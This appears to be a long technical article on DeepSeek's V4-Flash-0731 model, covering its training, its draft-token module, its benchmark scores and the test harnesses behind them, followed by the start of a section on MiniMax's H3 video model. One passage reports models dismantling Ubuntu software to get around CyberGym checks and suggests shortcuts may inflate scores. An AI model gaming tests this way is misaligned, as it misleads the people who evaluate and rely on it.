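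DeepSeek calls this a *reverse* KL loss because the student's probabilities come first. Each term is weighted by how likely the student is to choose the token, so the loss is high when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the teacher rates as unlikely. The penalty is much smaller when the student assigns a low probability to one of several answers that the teacher rates as likely. With the order reversed, training would push the student to cover everything the teacher might write, which can leave a smaller model with a blurred mixture of styles. Because the reverse form weights the loss by the student's probabilities, the student has to generate the answers used in training.

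Many developers save computation by comparing student and teacher only on the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek found that this made training unstable, so it compared their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at each step. In V3.2 it had combined the different skills through one mixed round of reinforcement learning, but in V4 it replaced that round entirely with distillation. According to the V4 report, merging specialists this way largely avoids the loss of ability that often comes with mixed training or with averaging the specialists' parameters. The American accusations concern where the specialists' training examples came from, which cannot be determined from the method.

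### What changed in July

The July update changed nothing described so far except the post-training, and DeepSeek did not explain how the new round differed from the earlier one. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* lists this difference and the model's knowledge cutoff date as undisclosed.

The best clue to the July update is what DeepSeek wrote six weeks later about V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek said it used no new algorithms in that model's post-training and credited essentially all of the improvement to more varied and more reliable practice tasks. Models built many of these tasks. For coding, one agent selected a public software project or a difficult session from DeepSeek's employees and outside partners, and designed a task with tests. Another set up the computer environment and removed anything that gave away the solution. Several more attempted the task, and an inspector looked for errors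 and ways to cheat. The number of teacher models in the final distillation rose from more than 10 to more than 40.

V4.1-Flash is a different model with its own pretraining, so none of this proves how DeepSeek made V4-Flash-0731. But it shows that DeepSeek was investing heavily in practice tasks for agents at about that time, and that it believed better tasks could produce large gains without any change in methods. If DeepSeek worked the same way in July, it achieved an unusually large improvement with routine methods.

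Outside researchers have found evidence that the two versions are closely related. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, had the Preview process a text and then gave its KV cache to V4-Flash-0731, which had to answer questions without processing the text itself. On two sets of questions, V4-Flash-0731 did about as well as with its own cache. On two others, which required combining facts from several passages, it scored 3 and 7 points lower out of 100. A cache could not be reused like this between two unrelated models, so the result fits DeepSeek's account that it retrained an existing model.

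Tao and colleagues also found that the update may have made V4-Flash worse at looking things up in a text. They filled texts with pairs of single tokens and asked the model for the partner of one token. With 512 tokens of text, the Preview was right 99 per cent of the time and V4-Flash-0731 95 per cent. With about 32,000 tokens, the Preview was right 56 per cent of the time and V4-Flash-0731 26 per cent, which rose to 31 per cent when V4-Flash-0731 used the Preview's cache instead of its own.

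An answer counted only if it began with the right token, so a model that started with an explanation would have failed. That probably does not explain the whole difference, because V4-Flash-0731 nearly always answered in the required form when the text was short. The test had only 192 questions at each length, and few real tasks resemble a long list of random pairs. But the result suggests that training a model intensively for agent work can weaken an ability that nobody was testing.

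When DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731 on 31 July, it also added native support for OpenAI's Responses format to its API, which already accepted OpenAI's older Chat Completions format and Anthropic's format. The Responses format suits agents because it treats tool calls and their results as separate items in a request. Codex uses this format, so programmers could now connect it to DeepSeek without translation software. DeepSeek did not say whether adapting V4-Flash to Codex meant training the model on tasks in Codex or only adjusting the interface. DeepSeek's servers provide support for the format, so it does not come with the downloaded weights.

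The July update also gave users more control over how much the model reasons. The Preview could answer without reasoning or reason at a "high" or "max" level. The model card for V4-Flash-0731, which the cloud company Crusoe reproduces with its copy of the weights, lists a third level, "low", for simple tasks. DeepSeek announced the same three levels for its API on 13 August.

### The draft module

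A module called DSpark raises the download's parameter count from 284 to 304 billion, the total that NVIDIA (2026) also gives in the model card for its own compressed version. Cheng, Yu and colleagues from DeepSeek and Peking University describe it in *DSpark* (2026). The module has three mixture-of-experts layers. If these are the same size as the layers in the main model, their experts contain about 19 billion parameters, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. The download is only 167 gigabytes because DeepSeek stores most of the expert parameters in four bits, or half a byte, each.

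DSpark uses *speculative decoding*. Normally the main model runs once for every token it writes. With DSpark, the small module drafts up to five tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single run. It accepts drafted tokens from left to right until it rejects one, discards the rest, and adds one token of its own. If it accepts three, the run produces four tokens.

The check is designed so that V4-Flash produces each possible text with exactly the same probability as it would without the drafting module. Suppose the module gives its drafted token a probability of 50 per cent and the main model gives it 40 per cent. The main model accepts the token with a probability of 40/50, or 80 per cent. If the main model gives the token at least as high a probability as the module does, it always accepts. After a rejection, the main model chooses a replacement in a way that corrects for the difference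 between the two sets of probabilities. DSpark therefore makes V4-Flash faster but cannot have contributed to the higher test scores.

To save time, the module does most of its calculations for all five positions at once. But if a reply could begin with "of course" or "no problem", a module that guesses each word independently may draft "of problem". DSpark therefore adds a small step that adjusts each guess to the token before it. As *DeepSeek’s DSpark Gains Velocity* explains, once the module has drafted "of", this step makes "course" more likely and "problem" less likely.

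Another component determines how much of the draft to check. It estimates the chance that each token will pass if the ones before it have passed. With estimates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the chance that all three tokens pass is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A server with little to do has spare capacity to check the third token. When the server is busy, the system cuts the draft short because the same computation could serve another customer.

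DeepSeek had been using DSpark on its servers for more than two months when it released V4-Flash-0731. It introduced the module two weeks after the Preview came out, replacing a simpler one that drafted a single token. Cheng and colleagues report that V4-Flash then generated text 60 to 85 per cent faster for each user while the servers produced the same total output. DeepSeek later published the Preview's unchanged weights with the module attached, and V4-Flash-0731 has the same structure.

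People who run the model themselves have to switch drafting on, and the benefit depends on the task. In a test on a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B accepted 68 per cent of drafted tokens in code but only 46 per cent in everyday chat, where the next word is harder to predict. The module computes a full draft every time, even when the main model rejects most of it.

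## Whether DeepSeek's reported gains hold up

DeepSeek released V4-Flash-0731 with scores on nine tests. The model card, which Crusoe reproduces, compares the model with both April previews and two competitors: GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | V4-Flash Preview | V4-Flash-0731 | Gain | V4-Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
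|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 61.8 | 82.7 | 20.9 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
| NL2Repo | 39.4 | 54.2 | 14.8 | 38.5 | 69.7 | 48.9 |
| CyberGym | 38.7 | 76.7 | 38.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 | – |
| DeepSWE | 7.3 | 54.4 | 47.1 | 12.8 | 58.0 | 46.2 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 49.7 | 70.3 | 20.6 | 55.9 | 76.2 | 59.9 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 15.8 | 25.2 | 9.4 | 16.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 |
| AutomationBench (public) | 10.8 | 25.1 | 14.3 | 12.8 | 27.2 | 12.9 |
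| DSBench-FullStack (internal) | 37.0 | 68.7 | 31.7 | 41.8 | 71.6 | 61.8 |
| DSBench-Hard (internal) | 25.8 | 59.6 | 33.8 | 31.1 | 71.7 | 54.5 |

V4-Flash-0731 beat V4-Pro Preview on all nine tests and GLM-5.2 on the eight where DeepSeek gave scores for both. It trailed Opus 4.8 on every test, by 0.5 to 15.5 points. In the card, DeepSeek calls the model "broadly competitive with the strongest proprietary models available", but it left Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 out of the comparison. Fable 5 already had an entry dated 9 June on the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*.

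### What the tests ask a model to do

Terminal Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands on a computer. *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, describes one task in which the model must train a text classifier on Yelp reviews, keep the file under 150 megabytes, and reach at least 0.62 accuracy on a private set of reviews. Automatic checks decide the result, and a model that fails any of them gets no credit for the task.

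In NL2Repo, the model has to write an entire software project from a written description. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, measures how many software-engineering problems a model resolves. In CyberGym, the model gets the code of a program with a known security flaw and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Toolathlon tests how well a model works with a wide range of tools and online services.

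A new round of post-training could have produced the jump on DeepSWE from 7.3 to 54.4, even though the gain looks too large for a model whose design and size did not change. Scores on long tasks can rise steeply when a model becomes slightly more reliable. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes about 8 per cent of such tasks. At 98.8 per cent per step, it completes about 55 per cent. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

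### DeepSeek's test conditions

DeepSeek ran V4-Flash-0731 on the public coding tests at maximum reasoning effort, using the "minimal mode" of its own DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek says this mode is for benchmarking and has only a file editor and a shell tool for running commands. Nobody outside the company could repeat the tests this way until DeepSeek released the harness two weeks later, alongside the official V4-Pro, as i-SCOOP's *DeepSeek Harness turns every part of an agent runtime into a swappable plugin* reports.

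A harness affects the score partly because it determines what the model sees. If a faulty program prints 5,000 lines with the error message in the last ten, and the harness passes on only the beginning, the model has to guess what went wrong or use another step to look. Harnesses also differ in their instructions, how they shorten a long history, and how much time they allow. A model may also do better with tools like those it was trained with. For this reason, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* explains, the test's leaderboard reports each score for a combination of model and agent software.

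In September, DeepSeek measured how V4.1-Flash's scores varied across eight set-ups, with the model, tasks and settings held constant. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports DeepSWE scores from 65.5 in the OpenCode harness to 74.2 in the mini-SWE harness. On Terminal Bench 2.1, scores ranged from 84.1 in OpenAI's Codex to 90.6 in the minimal mode of DeepSeek Harness. DeepSeek had also used minimal mode in training the model.

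The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, even with the same harness. Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.5 at 83.2 per cent on Terminal Bench 2.1 in Codex, while Vals AI lists it at 57.3 per cent, also in Codex. Different time limits and effort settings might explain the gap, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing them.

In its July notes, DeepSeek names the harness only for V4-Flash-0731, so the previews may have run in a different one. DeepSeek wrote in its change log on 21 August that it had tested "DeepSeek family models" in minimal mode, but that note accompanies a later set of scores. Indirect evidence suggests that the conditions were similar. According to the V4 technical report, DeepSeek tested the previews in April in an in-house framework with a command tool and a file-editing tool, much the same tools as in minimal mode. V4-Pro Preview scored about 72.0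 in that framework on a "Verified" subset of Terminal Bench 2.0. In the July table, it scored 72.1 on version 2.1, which corrected faulty tasks. If DeepSeek had used a much worse harness for the previews in July, that score should have fallen.

The gains are also too large for the harness to explain easily. Changing the harness changed V4.1-Flash's scores by at most 6.5 points on Terminal Bench and 8.7 on DeepSWE, whereas V4-Flash gained 20.9 and 47.1 points between April and July. But a different harness could easily reverse the 1.7-point lead over GLM-5.2 on Terminal Bench.

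Maximum effort matters more for predicting performance in daily use, because DeepSeek recommends the "high" setting for everyday agent tasks and "max" for more complex ones. Raising V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 lifted its Terminal Bench 2.1 score from 82.4 to 90.6, but the model wrote about two and a half times as much. In April, V4-Flash Preview gained almost nothing from the top setting, scoring 56.6 at high and 56.9 at max on Terminal Bench 2.0.

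Models sometimes pass a test by finding a way around it. In its September tests of coding agents, DeepSeek cut off internet access and deleted the code's version history, where a model might find the solution. It still caught models taking apart core Ubuntu software to find vulnerabilities in CyberGym. The July notes mention no such precautions, so some of the CyberGym gain may come from shortcuts.

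The two DSBench tests deserve the least weight. DeepSeek wrote them and could have trained its models on similar problems. It also keeps them private, so nobody else can check the results, though they do agree with those of the public tests.

### Independent tests

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran V4-Flash-0731 through DeepSeek's API on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, and published the results on the day of the release. The model scored 50, compared with 40 for V4-Flash Preview and 44 for V4-Pro Preview. It improved on every evaluation in the index while using 12 per cent fewer output tokens than its Preview, so the gain did not come simply from longer reasoning.

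The gains were uneven and largest in agent work, where the model rose 17 points to 79 per cent on Terminal Bench 2.1. It gained 9 points on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, to reach 17 per cent. It gained one point on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the Preview already did well. It also gained three points on a test of reasoning over long documents, so that test did not show the weakness Tao and colleagues found at looking up random pairs.

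Artificial Analysis also compares models on work tasks from professions such as finance, law and healthcare, in an evaluation called GDPval-AA v2. It reports the results as Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models' ratings predicts how often one would beat the other. V4-Flash rose from 1189 for the April version to 1559 for the July version. On the usual Elo scale, that 370-point gap means the July version would win about 89 per cent of comparisons between the two.

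Other testers ran Terminal Bench 2.1 under different conditions:

| Tester | Harness | Reasoning effort | V4-Flash-0731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Harness, minimal mode | max | 82.7 |
| Unnamed tester | Ante | max | 82.7 |
| Artificial Analysis | not stated | max | 79 |
| NVIDIA | not stated | max | 74.7 |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | high | 67.0 |

The exact match with DeepSeek's score comes from Daily News' *Independent Run Replicates DeepSeek V4 Flash's 82.7% Score on Terminal-Bench 2.1*. It reports 368 successes in 445 trials, five for each task, with a standard error of 1.79 points. It does not name who ran the test, so it is weaker evidence than the other results. NVIDIA ran the original weights as a baseline for its compressed version and had no obvious reason to understate their performance. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* confusingly lists DeepSeek's own 82.7 among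 independent evaluators' findings.

Vals AI's result is the most useful for comparing companies, because Vals AI ran nearly all the models in Terminus 2, a harness that none of the companies made. It also set a time limit. V4-Flash-0731 scored 15.7 points below DeepSeek's figure, but GLM-5.2 also dropped by 13.2 points and Opus 4.8 by 13.1. The three stayed close together, with GLM-5.2 at 67.8 and Opus 4.8 at 71.9. V4-Flash-0731 no longer led GLM-5.2, but they differed by less than one task out of 89.

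The Vals AI table also has an entry listed as "DeepSeek V4", with a score of 50.2. It is probably V4-Pro Preview, because it cost 24 cents per test, compared with 2 cents for V4-Flash-0731. If so, the small model led the large one by about 17 points in this harness, more than the 10.6 points DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's main claim that the small model outperforms the large one would then hold in a different harness, although the small model's absolute score did not.

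V4-Flash-0731 ranks high, but not first, in broader comparisons. Vals AI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports a score of 63.95 per cent on the company's combined index at high effort, which places it 14th of 42 models. In Code Arena, where developers choose the better of two models' attempts at the same web page, it entered seventh overall and third among open-weight models, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

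### Factual knowledge

Factual knowledge had been V4-Flash's clearest weakness, and none of the nine tests in the July table measures it on its own. In April, V4-Flash Preview correctly answered 34.1 per cent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 57.9 per cent for V4-Pro Preview. DeepSeek's V4 report attributed the gap to size, since a larger model can retain more information from pretraining.

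The July update did not change this. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, both versions of V4-Flash answered 37 per cent of questions correctly, but V4-Flash-0731 declined to answer more often than the Preview. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of admitting that it did not know, was 84 per cent. Out of 100 questions, it got 37 right, got about 53 wrong and declined to answer about 10. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives its overall score of −16. The Preview scored −23, which corresponds to about 60 wrong answers and about 3 questions declined.

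The new version is therefore a little more likely to decline a question it can't answer, but it still gives more wrong answers than correct ones. Some American models have a similar weakness. Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The weakness matters less when a model runs as an agent that can look things up than when someone asks it a question directly.

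### The distance to the American models

In April DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro Preview was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models on reasoning tests, where it scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate did not cover V4-Flash or agent work.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested V4-Pro Preview and put the lag at about eight months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and used nine covering security, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined them with a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

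pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI gave the five subject areas equal weight and converted the abilities to an Elo-like scale, on which V4-Pro Preview scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Those figures imply that GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4-Pro Preview would solve half the time.

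The size of the gap depended on the test. On GPQA Diamond, which DeepSeek also reports, V4-Pro Preview scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language, V4-Pro Preview scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Developers cannot train on tests they have never seen, so this pattern suggests DeepSeek's published scores overstated how well the model would do on unfamiliar work. But CAISI limited how many tokens each agent could use, which may have held back models that need many attempts.

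Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber-security. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts V4-Pro Preview's performance on 70 short tasks level with that of a model released five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, V4-Pro Preview did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at such work even when new.

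Neither institute appears to have published a test of V4-Flash-0731. NIST, which houses CAISI, lists evaluations of V4-Pro Preview, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 up to December, but none of the July model. Results for its close competitors give some guidance. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, yet CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test the institute had built. Kimi K3 outscored V4-Flash-0731 by seven points on the Artificial Analysis index. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

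The most direct evidence about V4-Flash-0731 comes from DeepSeek itself. Its September report includes the model's scores on harder tests, with those of two leading American models:

| Test | V4-Flash-0731 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 82.7 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| Terminal Bench 3.0 | 7.6 | 43.3 | 34.4 |
| Terminal Bench 4.0 | 7.0 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| CyberGym | 76.7 | – | 84.5 |
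| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9 | – | 74.3 |
| ExploitGym | 1.8 | 22.1 | 33.7 |

The older tests had become too easy to separate strong models from the strongest. On Terminal Bench 2.1, V4-Flash-0731 was about six points behind both GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. On Terminal Bench 4.0, which includes scientific tasks that require expert knowledge, GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly six times as many tasks as V4-Flash-0731, and Opus 5 completed more than seven times as many. Similarly, in the security tests, V4-Flash-0731 could usually trigger a known flaw in CyberGym but almost never turned flaws into working attacks in ExploitGym.

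How far V4-Flash-0731 lagged therefore depends on the comparison. On the Artificial Analysis index, it tied with Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Google had introduced a week earlier, and came within a point of GPT-5.6 Luna. Both are cheaper, faster models of the kind V4-Flash competes with. On Vals AI's version of Terminal Bench 2.1, V4-Flash-0731 scored 67.0, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, scored 70.8. This suggests a lag of at least five months behind the best models. The lag was probably longer on the hardest tests.

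### Changes between versions of the tests

Some tests changed between April and September, so comparing their old and new scores can mislead. Terminal Bench 2.1 corrected 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including some whose instructions did not match the checks. The April scores of 56.9 for V4-Flash Preview and 67.9 for V4-Pro Preview come from version 2.0 and are not comparable with the July score of 82.7. DeepSeek's table correctly uses new scores for the old models.

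Scores from different reports are not always comparable, because some of the benchmarks changed. V4-Flash-0731 scored 25.1 on AutomationBench in July and 37.7 in the September report. The model had not changed, but the later score comes from version 1.0.6 of the test. V4-Flash Preview scored 1395 on GDPval-AA in DeepSeek's April report, but only 1189 on version 2 of that benchmark. Toolathlon also became Toolathlon-Verified between April and July.

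### DeepSeek's releases from August to November

V4-Flash-0731 outscored DeepSeek's larger model for less than two weeks. The July table compared the small model after a new round of training with a Preview of the larger V4-Pro, which had not yet had its own. On 13 August the official V4-Pro scored 87.9 on Terminal Bench 2.1 and 62.7 on DeepSWE, up from 72.1 and 12.8 for the Preview. It beat V4-Flash-0731 on all nine tests in the July table, though by only half a point on Agents' Last Exam.

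Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, found no announcement page for the release and traced the scores from DeepSeek's WeChat group to a deleted Reddit post and then to a table on the forum Hacker News. In Vals AI's Terminal Bench run, the official V4-Pro scored 54.7, well below V4-Flash-0731. V4-Pro averaged more than 14 minutes per task, compared with 11 for V4-Flash, so it may have failed many tasks by running out of time.

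On 21 August DeepSeek added an experimental version of V4-Flash that could process images. It scored 83.9 on Terminal Bench 2.1, and DeepSeek described it as equal to V4-Flash-0731 on text.

V4.1-Flash replaced V4-Flash-0731 on 10 September. It scored 90.6 on Terminal Bench 2.1, above the 89.1 that DeepSeek listed for Opus 5. When Vals AI ran the benchmark, V4.1-Flash scored 74.5 and Opus 5 scored 84.6. On Terminal Bench 4.0, DeepSeek reported 31.2 for V4.1-Flash and 51.8 for Opus 5. DeepSeek acknowledged in its report that similar benchmark scores did not mean V4.1-Flash matched the leading closed models on the hardest work.

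V4.1-Flash is also larger than V4-Flash, with nearly twice as many parameters in its main network (552 billion) and another 196 billion in a separate memory module. Its higher scores therefore do not show how much further training could have improved the July model. A less serious problem is that DeepSeek's DeepSWE comparison mixes two test setups. It compares V4.1-Flash's 74.2 in mini-SWE with the 54.4 published in July for V4-Flash-0731 in minimal mode. V4.1-Flash scored 72.6 in minimal mode, which is still a gain of 18 points.

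An update on 17 October raised V4.1-Flash's scores to 77.0 on DeepSWE, again run in mini-SWE, and 42.3 on Terminal Bench 4.0. DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness for Terminal Bench, but its September report had named minimal mode for coding tests, so the switch could account for part of the 11-point rise on that test. On 13 November DeepSeek opened its app's web search, file reading and voice functions to outside developers, without announcing a new model.

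## How MiniMax H3 generates video with sound, and how well it does

H3 starts with random noise for the whole clip, picture and sound together, and refines all of it over dozens of passes, whereas DeepSeek's language model writes an answer one token at a time. MiniMax splits the work among three modules. H3-Context-IR writes a detailed description of the clip the user wants, H3-Base turns the description into video with stereo sound, and H3-Regenerate-2K makes a sharper version. H3-Base, the only module MiniMax published for download, normally produces video whose shorter side is 768 pixels (768p). Clips last between 4 and 15 seconds and run at 24 frames per second.

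### From a request to a script

One of the samples in MiniMax's model card is a ten-second clip set on the bridge of a starship. H3-Context-IR turned the request into a script with two shots. In the first, a captain in her late forties stands with her back to the camera and watches a fleet through a window. At 4.5 seconds the camera cuts to her face, a white flash fills the window as the fleet jumps to hyperspace, and the bridge shakes. A separate passage lists the sounds, including a rising electronic whine and a boom at the moment of the flash. Another describes the music, a French horn melody that builds to an orchestral peak and stops right after the jump. If a request doesn't specify details like these, H3-Context-IR may add them.

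When the user supplies several files, the module also has to identify what each one is for. In another sample, the user supplies a video of a young man in a pink suit holding a black lamb, and a recording of a man's voice. H3-Context-IR labels the video as the material to edit, its soundtrack as background music to reuse, and the recording as a guide to how the man should sound. The rest of the description can then refer to each item by its label. A request can include up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips, but no more than 12 files in total. Audio must come with at least one image or video.

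This step involves a lot of work that the user never sees. The starship request used 8,565 tokens, and a request to turn a photograph of a family dinner into an eight-second video used 22,822. The finished descriptions are much shorter than that, which fits MiniMax's account of a workflow with several stages and models. MiniMax considers the module critical to the quality of the result, and recommends that people who run H3-Base themselves either call the module online or build a substitute.

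### How H3-Base represents text, pictures and sound

H3-Base first converts its inputs into numbers. For text and pictures it uses Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that can process both. MiniMax takes the numbers that Qwen3-VL produces for each token at its 50th layer and passes them to H3's own transformer, without using any answers Qwen3-VL would write. These numbers reflect what the words and images mean in context. H3 therefore relies partly on another Chinese company's open model to interpret language, the kind of borrowing that Luong's feedback loop depends on.

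These numbers describe what is in a picture but do not preserve its exact appearance. Reference images and videos therefore also go through H3-VisualVAE, a *variational autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a video into a much smaller set of numbers, called *latents*, and the decoder rebuilds the video from them. H3's transformer works only with latents, and the decoder turns its final result into pixels.

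The encoder reduces the height and width of the video by a factor of 16 and the number of frames by a factor of 4. It stores 24 numbers at each point of the smaller grid. The transformer then groups every two-by-two square of points into one token, so each token covers 32 × 32 pixels across four frames. Those 4,096 pixels have three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers in total. The token holds 4 × 24 = 96 numbers, a 128th as many.

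For a ten-second clip like the starship sample, at 768 by 1,344 pixels, the token count works out as follows:

- Height: 768 / 32 = 24 tokens
- Width: 1,344 / 32 = 42 tokens
- One latent frame: 24 × 42 = 1,008 tokens
- Time: 10 seconds × 24 frames = 240 frames, and 240 / 4 = about 60 latent frames
- The whole clip: 1,008 × 60 = about 60,000 tokens

With half the spatial compression, each side of the grid would be twice as long and the clip would need four times as many tokens. Attention would have to compare sixteen times as many pairs of tokens:

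| | Spatial compression of 32 | Spatial compression of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid for one latent frame | 24 × 42 | 48 × 84 |
| Tokens per latent frame | 1,008 | 4,032 |
| Tokens for ten seconds | 60,480 | 241,920 |
| Pairs of tokens per attention layer | 3.7 billion | 58.5 billion |

The rest of the transformer's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so total computation would rise by a factor of between four and sixteen. MiniMax reports a fourfold gain in effective sequence length from its new compression, which is what doubling the spatial compression would give. TMTPost credited this saving for H3's low price.

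Strong compression makes small lettering and fine textures harder to reproduce, because the decoder has to rebuild them from very few numbers. The latents must also be easy for the transformer to predict. An autoencoder trained only to reproduce videos faithfully might pack the information into patterns that look almost random, which the transformer would struggle to learn. MiniMax says it trained for both goals, then trained a second decoder that needs less computing power and rebuilds pictures more accurately.

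H3-AudioVAE compresses the left and right audio channels separately, each from 32,000 samples per second to 40 tokens per second. Ten seconds of stereo sound therefore take 800 tokens, a little over one per cent of the number for the picture. Unlike reference images, reference audio does not pass through Qwen3-VL, so H3-Base receives it only as these compressed tokens and whatever H3-Context-IR has written about it.

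### From noise to a clip

H3-Base is a *diffusion* model. Training adds varying amounts of noise to the latents of real clips, and the model learns to estimate how to remove it. To make a new clip, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the description. Because the model was trained on so many real clips, the result looks like a real clip but doesn't match any of them.

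The settings in vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, a guide to running H3 with the open-source program vLLM, belong to a common form of the method called flow matching. It mixes clip and noise in a straight line:

x(t) = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε

Here x₀ stands for the latents of a real clip, ε for random noise, and *t* for the share of noise, which runs from 1 (only noise) to 0 (the finished clip). The model learns to estimate the direction from clip to noise, v = ε − x₀. In generation, the program takes small steps the opposite way:

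x(t − Δ) = x(t) − Δ · v

If a number in the latents should end up as 2 and starts, by chance, at −1, the correct direction is −1 − 2 = −3. A step of Δ = 0.25 moves the number to −1 − 0.25 × (−3) = −0.25, and three more steps bring it to 2. If the model's first estimate of the direction were exact, one big step would be enough. But many clips would fit the starship description, and when the input is pure noise, the model's best estimate points to a blurry average of them. After a small step, the latents contain faint shapes that fit some clips better than others, so the next estimate can be more definite.

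By default, H3 uses a schedule of 50 noise levels, which takes 49 passes through the transformer. The levels are not evenly spaced. A setting called the shift, *s*, changes each level *t* to a higher one:

t′ = s · t / (1 + (s − 1) · t)

The shift is 12 for video and 3 for sound. Halfway through the schedule, at t = 0.5, the picture is still 6 / 6.5 = 92 per cent noise, while the sound is 75 per cent noise. The picture stays above 97 per cent noise for the first 14 passes. Neighbouring patches of video resemble one another, so the general layout remains visible through a good deal of noise. The model therefore has to decide the layout at very high noise levels, and the schedule gives it many passes at those levels.

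MiniMax used a form of distillation to reduce the work in each step. Diffusion models usually run twice per step, once with the description and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two results so that the clip follows the description more closely. MiniMax trained H3-Base to produce the exaggerated result in a single run. Other developers have since reduced the number of steps to four or eight in FastH3, a family of models built on H3's published weights. vLLM reports that one version generates a 15-second clip at 768p in 10.8 seconds on eight NVIDIA B300 chips.

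### The transformer

H3's transformer has 52 layers and 33 billion parameters. It is *dense*, meaning it has no separate experts and every token passes through the same main parameters. The tokens for the description, the reference material, the picture and the sound form one sequence. Tokens in H3 can attend in both directions because the whole clip exists from the start in noisy form, whereas a token in V4-Flash can attend only to earlier tokens.

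H3 keeps sound and picture together by generating them at the same time, whereas older systems often generate a silent video and then add sound with a second model. In the starship clip, the tokens for the boom and the flash can draw on each other while both are still being generated. To record each token's position in time, height and width, the model rotates parts of the token's query and key by angles that depend on that position. When the model compares two tokens, the result reflects how far apart they are in each of the three dimensions.

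About 13 billion of the 33 billion parameters do one narrow job. The transformer has to behave differently when its input is almost all noise and when the clip is nearly finished, so every layer adjusts its numbers to the noise level. The technique is called adaptive layer normalisation, or AdaLN, and its common form is:

y = (1 + a(t)) · x̂ + b(t)

x̂ is a number in the layer after rescaling to a standard range, and y is the adjusted number. The model works out a(t) and b(t) from the noise level *t*. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, for example, an x̂ of 1 becomes 1.3. H3 has separate AdaLN parameters for different kinds of token, which is nearly the only place where it treats sound and picture differently.

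The values of *a* and *b* do not depend on what the clip is about. Anyone who always uses the same noise levels can calculate them once, store them, and leave the 13 billion parameters out of memory. At two bytes per parameter, that reduces the transformer from about 66 gigabytes to about 40. MiniMax included all the parameters in the download because developers need them to train the model further.

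H3 does far more calculation for a short clip than V4-Flash does for a typical answer. V4-Flash processes each token of its answer once, using 13 billion parameters. For ten seconds of video, H3 puts about 60,000 video tokens through roughly 20 billion parameters 49 times, which is equivalent to processing about three million tokens once. To reduce the computation needed for attention, MiniMax introduced *sparse attention*, which compares each token with only some of the others, in the last stage of training. The first public release of the weights came with code for full attention only.

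### Regenerating the clip at 2K

Video systems commonly produce high resolution with an upscaler, a separate model that adds plausible detail to a low-resolution video. The upscaler's only input is that video, so if the label on a milk carton is just a few blurred pixels, it fills in plausible letters that may be wrong.

H3-Regenerate-2K feeds the 768p clip and the user's original inputs back into H3, which generates the clip again at the higher resolution. If those inputs included a photograph of the carton, the model can copy the label from the photograph. MiniMax says regenerating the clip recovers small text and fine detail that an upscaler often cannot restore. The method also needs no new kind of model, because H3 uses the 768p clip as one more piece of reference material.

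The method takes a lot of computation. A 2K picture in the usual widescreen format has 2,560 by 1,440 pixels, which gives 80 × 45 = 3,600 tokens per latent frame and 216,000 for ten seconds of video. That is about 3.6 times as many tokens as at 768p, and nearly 13 times as many pairs of tokens in full attention. These figures leave out the tokens of the 768p clip.

### One model for many tasks

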